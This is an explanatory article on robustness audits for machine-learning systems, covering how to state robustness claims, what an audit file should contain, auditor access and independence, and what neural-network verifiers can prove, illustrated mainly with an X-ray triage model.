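# Robustness audits in machine-learning operations: what they should contain and how to make them routine

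## What a robustness audit is, and what it adds to testing

A robustness audit is a structured judgement of whether the evidence shows that a machine-learning system will keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. The change may be accidental, as when a hospital buys a different make of X-ray machine, or deliberate, as when somebody alters an image to make the model misread it. Auditors use tests, each of which measures how the system behaves under one particular change, along with other evidence such as training records, documentation and logs. They normally carry out the audit before release, and may need to repeat it if the system or its surroundings change.

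Developers usually test a model on held-out data, examples chosen at random from the data they collected and kept out of training. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, explains that the error on these examples is a good estimate of future error as long as new data resemble the old. Suppose clinicians at one hospital write notes on the X-rays of sick patients. Because the data were split at random, the notes appear in both the training and the held-out images. A model that has learnt to look for handwriting will score well on the held-out images, but not at a hospital where nobody writes on X-rays.

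Researchers have repeatedly found this failure in chest X-ray models. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 images from three institutions to test how well pneumonia models transfer between hospital systems. Freiesleben and Grote cite that work as an example of a model relying on irrelevant cues, such as hooks at the edge of the image. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found that COVID-19 models performed well on images from familiar sources but poorly on images from new ones, because the networks could pick up differences between X-ray machines.

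A small experiment in two Spanish hospitals shows how much a model's performance can fall on images from another hospital or machine. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 images from one Fujifilm device model in one hospital, then tested it on four sets of 94 images. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). On images from the same Fujifilm model in the other hospital, AUC fell by about 0.10. It was 0.19 below the starting score on a Carestream machine there, and 0.34 below it on a General Electric (GE) machine, where the model did no better than guessing. The researchers consider the most important factor to be the machine's response function, the rule that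 turns X-ray exposure into pixel values. They attribute the further drop of about 0.15 between the Carestream and GE images to it, although the GE machine's image processing also differed. The exact sizes mean little with one network and so few images, but the held-out score from the first hospital gave no indication that performance would fall so far.

### Where an audit sits in the life of a model

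Machine-learning operations, or MLOps, is the set of practices and software an organisation uses to train, release, monitor and update its models. The work has five steps, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) finds robustness work in most of them. First, engineers prepare the data by cleaning them, and may also build test sets with added noise, blur or changed lighting. Second, they train the model, and can harden it by mixing manipulated inputs into the training data. Third, they evaluate how the trained model behaves under stated conditions. Fourth, they release it for use. Fifth, they monitor it for as long as it runs, which includes watching for inputs that differ from the training data and deciding when to retrain.

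A pre-deployment audit takes place between evaluation and release. An organisation can add a release gate here, which is a check that a model version must pass before it goes into use, and base the release decision on the auditor's conclusion. The auditor reviews all the earlier steps, because a flaw in the evidence often starts in the data. The conclusion holds for the version and conditions the auditor examined. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that new production data, a changed model or a changed setting can each make it out of date.

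Freiesleben and Grote also separate testing robustness from improving it, two tasks that are easy to confuse in practice. A test can show that a model does badly on images from a new scanner. To improve the model, the team goes back to training, where it might vary the backgrounds of the training images or add images from that scanner. If it adds those images, the scanner is no longer new to the model, so the auditor needs a different one to test whether the model copes with new scanners.

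### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Robustness is a system's ability to keep its behaviour within stated limits when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. The definition depends mainly on what is stated, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

The "of what" is some measure of performance, and the right measure depends on which mistakes do harm. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects videos for children, which can reject some harmless videos as long as it lets hardly anything harmful through. For a system that looks for shoplifters, false alerts may be acceptable if it catches most thieves. A test that tracks overall accuracy could miss the harmful mistakes in both cases.

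"To what" names the change. Freiesleben and Grote split this further into four terms: a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far it changes) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). A target *T* is robust if every change *m* in the domain moves *T* by at most the tolerance α. If a model flags 94% of true cases on familiar scanners and α is 4 percentage points, it must flag at least 90% on the others. This definition limits only how much the target changes, so a model that flags 60% of cases everywhere is stable but of little use to a hospital. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good performance under training conditions as a precondition of robustness. A fixed floor, such as 90% whatever the starting point, also rules out such a model.

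Changes are broadly either deliberate or natural. An attacker may make an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gets it wrong. To test for this, the evaluator needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Natural change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data developers built the model on and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift that develops over time after release is called drift. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. For example, loan applicants who learn how a scoring model works may rearrange their finances to suit it, in which case the model has helped cause the distribution shift.

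Testing a model against attacks gives a buyer little evidence of how it will handle data from a new source, and the reverse is also true. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers, both convolutional networks (a standard design for images) that detect disease. Researchers tested the kidney cancer classifier, which reads tissue slides, against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. They trained the tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

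### The parts of a robustness claim

A robustness claim states which system keeps which behaviour, under which conditions, and to what measurable standard. An auditor can judge such a claim, but not the bare statement that "the model is robust". The running example here is the claim that an X-ray triage model keeps a sensitivity of at least 0.90 on images from scanner types absent from its training data. Triage software sorts incoming X-rays so that radiologists see the abnormal or urgent ones first. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (2025) links this use to backlogs and a shortage of radiologists.

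| Part of the claim | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|
| System | One identified version of the triage model, with its decision threshold fixed |
| Behaviour | Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags |
| Conditions | Images from scanner types absent from the training data |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 0.90, set before anyone runs the test |
| Exclusions | Deliberately altered images; X-rays of children |

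The claim lists exclusions because readers tend to assume that a claim covers anything it doesn't mention. These exclusions are invented, and a real developer would have others.

Even a claim this specific is incomplete. A model that flags every image has a sensitivity of 1.00, so a hospital would also want a limit on false alarms. It also matters whether 0.90 applies to all new scanners pooled or to each type. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial breast-cancer model on 22,673 screening images from a Swiss programme. With one threshold for every machine, sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and on GE devices but 65.7% on Philips devices. The pooled figure, 83.8%, matched none of the three. The Philips images included only 35 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 81%, but even the upper limit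 is well below 0.90. A separate threshold for Philips raised sensitivity only to 77.1%, even when measured on the same images used to choose it. It is therefore safer to require the X-ray claim to hold for each scanner type separately.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) covers three other systems, and all three did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so Philips images are not hard for AI in general. Setting the systems' thresholds on Philips images and then applying those thresholds to GE images cut the cancer detection rate by 13% to 33%. The weakness depends on the combination of model and machine, so each combination has to be tested.

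### How an audit differs from a test

A robustness test measures how a system behaves under a defined change or attack, and the tester compares the resulting number with the acceptance criterion. An auditor asks whether the data, the method, the scope and the tester's independence are good enough for that number to support the claim about the system's robustness.

A real result shows how much a test and an audit can differ. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a chest X-ray product at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Its sensitivity for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 90%. If a vendor offered this figure to support the example claim, it would pass the test.

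An auditor would start with the data. The 90% comes from only 21 cases, of which the software found 19. The 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%, so the software could miss more than a quarter of cases. Every patient in the study had also had a CT scan, so they may have been sicker than the people who come for an ordinary chest X-ray.

Radiologists used the CT scan to confirm each abnormality, then counted it only if they also judged it visible on the X-ray. This is defensible, because no reader can find what the X-ray does not show, but it means the figure measures sensitivity only for visible disease. A hospital that wants to know how many collapsed lungs would be missed needs a figure that also counts those not visible on the X-ray.

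The claim concerns scanner types absent from the training data. Basar and colleagues list the scanners at each hospital and state that the developer had not used these images, but the training images could still have come from the same scanner types. The product manual, as they report it, describes over 300,000 training images from mobile and fixed units, which does not settle the question.

To assess independence, the auditor would ask who chose the cases, who labelled them and who gains from a pass. Here the radiologists finished labelling before they saw the software's output, which removes one obvious source of bias. None of these points is a fault in the study, which was designed to measure the product at its default threshold and describes its comparisons between hospitals as exploratory. But a vendor would be misusing the study's 90% figure by citing it for a claim it was never meant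 to support.

A successful audit adds assurance, meaning that someone who did not do the testing has justified confidence in a claim. Owotogbe and colleagues list 44 requirements for achieving assurance.

### Access and independence

How much an auditor can establish depends on their access. With black-box access, the auditor can only query the model and observe its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect internals, such as learned weights and intermediate computations. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, including data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

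The last of these matters most for the X-ray claim. In the breast-cancer study, a company executive told Blum and colleagues that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company had published no details. Anyone who can query the model can measure 65.7% on Philips images, but that result doesn't show whether Philips images were absent from the training data or merely rare, and the weights contain no list of scanners. Black-box access can also be more or less complete. Basar and colleagues had the software's yes-or-no outputs without the underlying scores, so they could not work out how it would have performed at another threshold.

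Audits also differ in who carries them out, and the usual terms come from quality-system auditing. In an internal audit, the organisation examines its own system, preferably using staff who did not build it. In a second-party audit, a customer or another party with a direct interest examines the system, for instance a hospital group considering buying the triage model. In a third-party audit, an outside body with no stake in the sale does so. More independent auditors often have less access. An internal auditor can probably open the training records the same day, but may report to the manager who wants the release. An outside auditor does not report to that manager, but sees only what the developer hands over voluntarily or because a contract or law requires it.

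### No agreed definition

Machine learning has no single accepted definition of robustness. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight concepts across 274 records, including robustness to missing data, wrong labels, new populations and adversarial attack. Two suppliers could therefore both call a product robust, each with evidence, and mean entirely different things. Researchers also disagree about how to measure robustness. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the common practice of inferring it from task accuracy and proposes another measure.

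Official documents have not settled what counts as robust. Tamponi and colleagues report that a technical document on neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", while Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level. No finite set of tests could show that a system meets the ISO and IEC definition.

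There is also a logical reason to distrust sweeping definitions of robustness. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) considers a natural definition that requires a model to give the same answer for any two images within some fixed small distance of each other. Suppose a model flags one X-ray but not another, and a chain of realistic images connects the two, each within that distance of the next. Since the model flags the first image, the definition requires it to flag each one after it, including the last, which it does not flag. Where such chains exist, only a model that flags everything or nothing can satisfy the definition. Hornischer's main theorem reaches a similar result without the chain, starting from four properties that most people would want robustness and trustworthiness to have.

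A useful classifier must give different answers to different inputs, and near the boundary between two answers, some small changes to the input will change the output. If a claim of robustness covers all small changes, with no exclusions and no permitted failure rate, an auditor can therefore send it back for rewriting before looking at any test results.

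## What an audit should contain

Once a developer has stated a claim precisely enough to judge, the auditor decides what evidence to collect. The most detailed list so far appears to be the 44 requirements published in October 2026 by Owotogbe and colleagues, most at Tilburg University and the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science in the Netherlands. They call these "meta-requirements" because each one states what any robustness audit should cover, but not how.

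### Where the 44 requirements come from

The researchers first searched three databases and Google Scholar for academic papers published between January 2019 and February 2026, and found 2,890 records. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 606 papers to read in full. They scored the 88 relevant ones for quality and kept 74. One researcher then picked out the passages relevant to auditing, grouped those that raised the same concern, and turned each group into a requirement. A colleague checked the results. This produced 43 requirements in 16 categories, from data quality to staff training.

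Support for the requirements is uneven. About 50 of the 74 papers back defining the scope of the audit, while five back keeping logs. The team set no minimum number of papers, which is reasonable, since a concern can matter even if few academics write about it. The search terms are a bigger limitation. A paper had to contain a word such as "developer" or "stakeholder", and also "interview" or "survey". The researchers accept that this filter may have excluded technical work on robustness. They also left out company documents and other non-academic sources, so the list probably covers the organisation of an audit better than the measurements.

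The team then asked 1,720 people who work with AI, found through LinkedIn and GitHub, whether they agreed with the requirements. Of these, 143 (8.3%) replied. The team discarded 15 replies that looked random or inconsistent. The remaining 128 people each rated all 43 requirements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were a 4 or a 5.

Every requirement had majority support. Agreement ranged from 113 of the 128 respondents, for making audit tools compatible with the systems a company already runs, to 92, for having auditors involve stakeholders according to risk. The researchers labelled 41 of the 43 requirements "strongly supported", meaning that they had a median rating of at least 4 and agreement from at least 75% of respondents. The requirement for an independent review had agreement from 97 people, one more than the 75% threshold required.

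Two respondents noticed that the list omitted models, data and services supplied by other companies. The researchers went back to the 74 papers, found support for the point, and added a 44th requirement. They added it after the survey, so nobody has rated it.

### What the survey can show

Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24. About 40% had less than a year's experience assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. Only 42 of the 128 reported taking part in a robustness audit or assessment, although 73 had done robustness testing. The sample is mostly people early in their careers, few of whom can have seen what happens when an audit goes wrong. It is also hard to know what the other 92% of those invited think, and people who consider a long list of audit requirements pointless are probably less likely to spend 15 to 30 minutes rating it.

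Even with a larger and more senior sample, the survey would show only whether people think a requirement matters. Every item described something desirable, so respondents had little reason to disagree. Disagreeing with the item on data quality, for example, would have meant arguing that auditors needn't check their test data for errors. Respondents also didn't have to choose between items, so the ratings are little help to a company with one auditor and two weeks.

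A sensible requirement can also fail in practice. Auditors who look for the cause of a failure may identify the wrong one, or find the right one only after the release. Researchers would need a trial to show that the list works. They could give several auditors the same X-ray model, with a known weakness on one type of scanner, give only half of them the list, and compare how many in each half find the weakness and how long they take. Owotogbe and colleagues propose comparing audits with and without their requirements, and acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the list in a real audit.

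Deloitte, which sells audit services, provided some of the funding. The researchers say the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to submit the paper.

### What respondents objected to

The comments are more useful than the ratings. Respondents wrote 586 usable comments, and the researchers classified 394 of them as requests to refine a requirement, for instance by narrowing it or stating when it applies.

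One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed requirements that vary with the level of risk. This objection seems right. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) compares two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. If the photo booth fails, a customer is annoyed or left out of the picture, but if the screening tool fails, a child may die or a family may be split up for no reason. The maker of the photo booth could reasonably stop at a short claim, a few tests and a signature.

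Respondents also questioned dashboards, which are screens that chart a system's measurements. One thought them optional, and two others warned that they should not replace a documented record. Dashboard charts change as new data arrive, but an auditor investigating a failure needs to know what the people who approved the release saw when they approved it.

Another objection concerned MLOps. Hardly anyone disputed its value, and 84% agreed that teams should build robustness checks into their pipelines. But one respondent called this integration "important but not foundational", and another questioned whether a valid audit depends on mature MLOps. It probably doesn't, since a company that releases one model a year can freeze the version, run the tests by hand and reach a sound conclusion. Automation becomes hard to avoid when a company releases a new version every week, because it has to repeat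 the tests each time.

Finally, one respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Some survey items had the audit applying fixes, such as changes to the way a model is trained. In the final list, the auditor instead assesses whether a fix worked. This is an improvement because an auditor who designs a fix ends up judging their own work, but some of the ratings apply to the wording before this change.

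The researchers did not remove or merge any requirements, although respondents pointed out overlaps, for example between the items on shared measures, shared terms and shared tools. A shorter list could cover the same content.

### The audit file

The 44 requirements are too many and too general to give an auditor as a form. Several, such as staff training and a common vocabulary, concern the organisation, which can deal with them once in its procedures. Most of the rest fit into ten entries in an audit file, the set of documents on which an auditor bases a conclusion about one claim. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions in checklists because people start answering them mechanically. Each entry should therefore be a description or a result, not an answer such as "Data quality checked: yes", which is no use to later readers.

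The file starts with the claim and its exclusions, and the auditor adds the reason for each exclusion. For the X-ray model, leaving out children is acceptable if the hospital will never use the model on a child, but it is a serious gap if the hospital has a children's ward.

The entry on data provenance and coverage describes where the test images came from, who labelled them, how they were processed, and which patients and conditions they include. Since the X-ray claim is about new scanner types, the auditor also needs a list of the scanners in the training data and a list of those in the test data.

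The next component is a test plan, with pass criteria that the team fixes in advance. If the sensitivity threshold is 0.90, the plan should specify whether it applies to the measured sensitivity or to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose the test includes 200 confirmed cases from each scanner type. The model has to flag 180 of them to pass under the first rule and 189 under the second. A model that flags 184 would pass only under the first, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the result could decide whether the model passes. The auditor should check that the plan was written before the first test run and that it also sets a limit on false alarms.

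The auditor then records the results in the file by subgroup. Suppose the developer tests 200 cases from each of three scanner types, A, B and C, under the stricter rule. The model flags 195 cases from A, 194 from B and 171 from C, so it fails on C. The combined result, 560 out of 600 or 93%, would have passed. Age, sex, and mobile or fixed equipment should have their own rows too, but the number of cases in each row soon becomes small. If only 15 of the cases from C are patients over 85, the auditor should record the result and state that there are too few cases for a verdict. Owotogbe and colleagues apply the same principle to limits on money and time. If a team has the resources for only some of the tests, it should narrow its conclusion to match.

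The auditor must then find out why the model fails on images from scanner C. The cause may lie outside the model, such as in software that converts the scanner's images before the model receives them. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to reproduce a suspected failure, and warn against treating automated explanations of a model's output as proof, because they can be unstable or misleading. Engineers could take images from scanner A that the model flagged correctly, alter the pixel values to imitate scanner C, and run the model again. If it misses about as many cases as it did on real images from C, the pixel values are a likely cause. If it still flags nearly all of them, the engineers should look at other possible causes, such as differences between the hospitals' patients.

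The auditor has to test the model again after each fix. Suppose the engineers add a step that converts images from C to the scale of A. The auditor needs fresh images from C, because the engineers used the old ones to design the conversion. The retest should also include A and B and the false-alarm rate, since the fix can cause problems elsewhere. The original result of 171 should stay in the file, because if a team retests until the model passes and saves only the last result, readers will think the model is better than it is.

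The other four entries are shorter. In this fictional example, the hospital sees 400 true cases a year.

| Entry | X-ray model |
|---|---|
| Outside dependencies | Image-processing software inside each scanner, which the manufacturer updates; a base network from another company, whose training data the auditor could not inspect |
| Residual risk | At a sensitivity of 0.90, the model fails to flag 40 true cases a year. These wait in the ordinary queue, and a radiologist still reads every image |
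| Expiry conditions | A new model version or threshold; a scanner type not in the file; an update to a scanner's software; sensitivity below 0.90 in a quarterly sample; 12 months from signature |
| Decision-maker | The developer's head of clinical safety, by name, with the date and any conditions on the release |

The entry on outside dependencies meets the requirement drawn from the survey. A developer can start from a software bill of materials, which lists the components of a program, or from the AI version, which also covers models and datasets. Such a list identifies the supplier of the base network but may contain little about how the supplier trained it. The auditor should therefore add what they could not examine and how much that weakens the conclusion.

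Residual risk is the harm that remains possible after all the fixes. It is easier to judge as a number of patients than as a percentage. It also depends on what the hospital does with the model's output. Forty errors a year do much less harm if they delay the reading of X-rays than if they leave X-rays unread.

Expiry conditions state in advance which changes call for a new audit. A software update to a scanner can justify one because it may change every image the model receives. One survey respondent objected to reassessment after every minor change, and reassessment would indeed waste time if the developer had only changed the font on the results screen.

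The last entry names the person with authority over the release. The auditor judges whether the evidence supports the claim, but this person has to accept the residual risk. If the file names only a department, it will be hard to establish later who accepted that risk. Owotogbe and colleagues also want organisations to settle who investigates problems after release and who approves continued use when a problem has no complete solution. The file should also disclose who chose the auditor and who pays them.

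### Raji's five stages and the ISO standards

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out an ordered process for internal audits before release. They describe auditing as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

The process has five stages. During scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, and hardly touch the system itself. During mapping, they work out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. Third, they collect documents, including a datasheet on how each dataset was gathered and a model card describing a model's intended use and measured performance. If a document is missing, they may have the product team write it. Fourth, they run tests chosen according to the risks they have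 already listed. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the original expectations, draw up a repair plan with the engineers and write the report. They can also recommend abandoning the product.

This order would help with the X-ray model. If an engineer mentioned in an interview that scanners differ in how they turn exposure into pixel values, the auditors would add new scanners to the list of possible failures and look for test images from them. Auditors who begin with whatever test images are available may never test the model on images from the scanner that makes it fail.

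The process has a different aim from a robustness audit, however. The auditors judge a product against the company's own ethical principles, and Raji and colleagues treat technical reliability as a related but separate matter. They also don't set a pass mark for how similar a model's performance has to be across groups of people, saying only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. A robustness auditor can use the five stages but has to add acceptance criteria before testing begins. Raji and colleagues demonstrate the process only on two invented products, the photo booth and the child-abuse tool, so their evidence that it would catch real faults is as weak as the evidence for the 44 requirements.

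The ISO/IEC 24029 series is narrower and covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report, surveys assessment methods and lists many performance measures. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic. ISO (2023) published Part 2 in August 2023. It covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves. An undated catalogue entry lists the identical European version, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, as "in development". Part 3, which should add tests and metrics, was unfinished when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025.

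An auditor could draw on the series when checking a test plan. But the choice of scanner types and the threshold of 0.90 depend on the hospital and its patients, so no general standard can supply them. The series also does not cover systems that use other kinds of model, such as decision trees. Price is a smaller obstacle; ISO charges 135 Swiss francs for Part 2. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright keeps these standards from public view, which is one reason researchers often use their own definitions.

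### How much access an auditor needs

The access a developer grants limits how much of the file an auditor can complete. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. As far as was publicly known in January 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems had received little more than query access.

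A model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, so they tend to find the failures they already had in mind. A developer who knows the test cases can also adjust the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Auditors who can only query a system cannot examine its parts separately. Suppose the X-ray product has a filter that rejects poor images, and the software reports "no abnormality" for each rejected image. An outside auditor would see missed cases on scanner C but could not tell whether the filter or the model caused them. The developer might then retrain the model when the fault was in the filter.

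White-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, allows stronger tests. The auditor can calculate how the model's output would change with each pixel and use this to construct adversarial examples. Without that access, the auditor has to estimate those changes from many queries, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' politics. Sample conversations without such flattery prove little. It is better evidence if a separate classifier cannot tell from the model's internal signals whether the user is conservative or liberal, because the model could hardly adapt to something it does not represent. An auditor could similarly test whether a classifier can identify the make of scanner from the X-ray model's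 internal signals. Casper and colleagues admit that these techniques are imperfect and still under development.

Outside-the-box access saves auditors work and helps them choose better tests. If they can see the developer's own results, they can concentrate on conditions the developer never tried. Training records may also reveal shortcuts that point to likely weaknesses.

Developers restrict access partly because they fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which other people could then misuse. An audit may also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the developer's reputation or lead to lawsuits. Some developers dispute that more access would help. While lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper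 and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. A developer can let auditors run their analyses remotely, through an interface that never releases the model's weights. It can also invite them to work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can add confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules, which are normal in financial auditing. On-site work is expensive, however, and researchers have not yet settled how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure. Developers may also resist an audit for fear of embarrassment or legal liability, which is understandable, but those risks give customers a reason to want one.

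*From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Querying a model yields evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only for the inputs the auditor tries, and only if the developer provides the same version that it sells. Setting black-box access as the minimum still allows for audits that require more, and the paper leaves open when auditors need it.

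The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For the X-ray model, queries and well-labelled images are enough to measure sensitivity, but only the training records can show that a scanner type is new. Access to the weights would help trace the failure on scanner C, and would matter much more if the claim covered deliberately altered images, which it excludes. Casper and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns such attacks, so it applies less strongly to a claim about ordinary changes of equipment.

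Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their level of access, whatever it is, because readers cannot interpret the result without knowing it. They also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unjustified trust. For the X-ray model, the auditor could write that they had unlimited queries to one version and saw the list of training scanners at the developer's office, but had no access to the weights. They would also say that the explanation for the failure on scanner C rests only on tests with altered images.

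## What proofs and statistics can establish

Some evidence in an audit file carries a guarantee. A mathematical proof can establish that no change below a given size will alter the model's answer on a particular image, and a statistical bound can put an upper limit on how often the model fails on cases like those tested. Both guarantees depend on conditions that are easy to forget once a result is in a report.

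### Local robustness

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. A model *f* is locally robust at an input *x* if its prediction stays the same for every input *x′* within a distance ε (epsilon) of *x*:

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

Researchers often define the distance as the largest change in any single pixel. A simple greyscale image has 256 brightness levels, numbered 0 to 255. With ε = 2/255, all the pixels may change at once, each becoming up to two levels lighter or darker.

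Nobody can check this by trying all the possibilities, since even a 100-pixel image has about 10⁷⁰ versions in which every pixel is within two levels of its original value. A verifier, a program that tries to prove or disprove such a property, works with ranges of values instead.

Local robustness measures only stability, so a model can be locally robust on an image it misclassifies. It also applies to one image at a time. To summarise results across many images, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

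### How a verifier bounds the output

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function, layer after layer. In most networks that researchers verify, this function is ReLU, which returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero.

Suppose a toy network has one input, *x*, and flags an image when its output is positive. For the original image *x* is 0, and the permitted changes let it range from −1 to 1. The hidden layer has two units, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), and the output is 1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*). The verifier first calculates that each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1. From those ranges, it calculates that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Since that range includes negative numbers, the verifier has not proved that the network flags the image under every permitted change.

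The output never actually falls below 0.5. The figure of −0.5 comes from treating both units as equal to 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1. Better verifiers avoid this problem by bounding each unit with a straight line in *x* instead of a fixed number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never more than (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so the output is at least 0.5 and the network flags the image whatever the change.

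Straight-line approximations also leave gaps, which build up in a deep network. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one where a ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. In each case that ReLU is a straight line, so it needs no approximation. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves every case, finds an input that breaks the property (a counterexample) or runs out of time.

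Exactly verifying a network with *n* ReLUs can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but a fast method for finding one, or ruling one out, in every network would also solve a large class of hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

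Logic puzzles provide the link to those problems. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) equals 1 when this condition holds and 0 when it fails. A network can add up such expressions, and extra ReLUs can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Deciding whether any input produces a full score is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks built this way to catch faulty verifiers, which is possible because the right answers are known in advance.

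NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. The *Reluplex* method avoids many of the splits by letting the recorded input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily, repairing the disagreements as it goes, and splitting a ReLU only when necessary (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). Katz and colleagues tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

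### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition compared thirteen verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four sets of problems show that an auditor can infer little from a network's size about how hard it is to verify.

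| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small images, plain networks (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. But some of its 18 problems change only one pixel, so its inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can handle every network of that size. The team that proposed the two vision transformers, a newer design related to language models, shrank them to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters to make verification feasible. Success rates also depend on which problems people submit. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that a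 simple method could verify, so a verifier might do better on an ordinary set of images.

Training a network so that verifiers can prove things about it reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained for this purpose. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, a network trained for ε = 2/255 classified 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Results for X-ray models may be better or worse, but a hospital would be unlikely to give up that much accuracy for proofs about changes it may never encounter.

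Verifiers mostly cannot handle language models. In the competition's text problems, a language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the lists. Verifiers examine only the small network. A proof covers every point in a box of such lists, but the language model might turn a harmless rewording into a list outside the box.

A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The winner did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in Agate's code for writing out counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the model, but a claimed proof can't be checked as quickly. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check. For now, an auditor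 can run a second verifier and look at how both perform on problems with known answers. Who wrote a verifier is a weaker guide to its reliability. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with no recorded errors.

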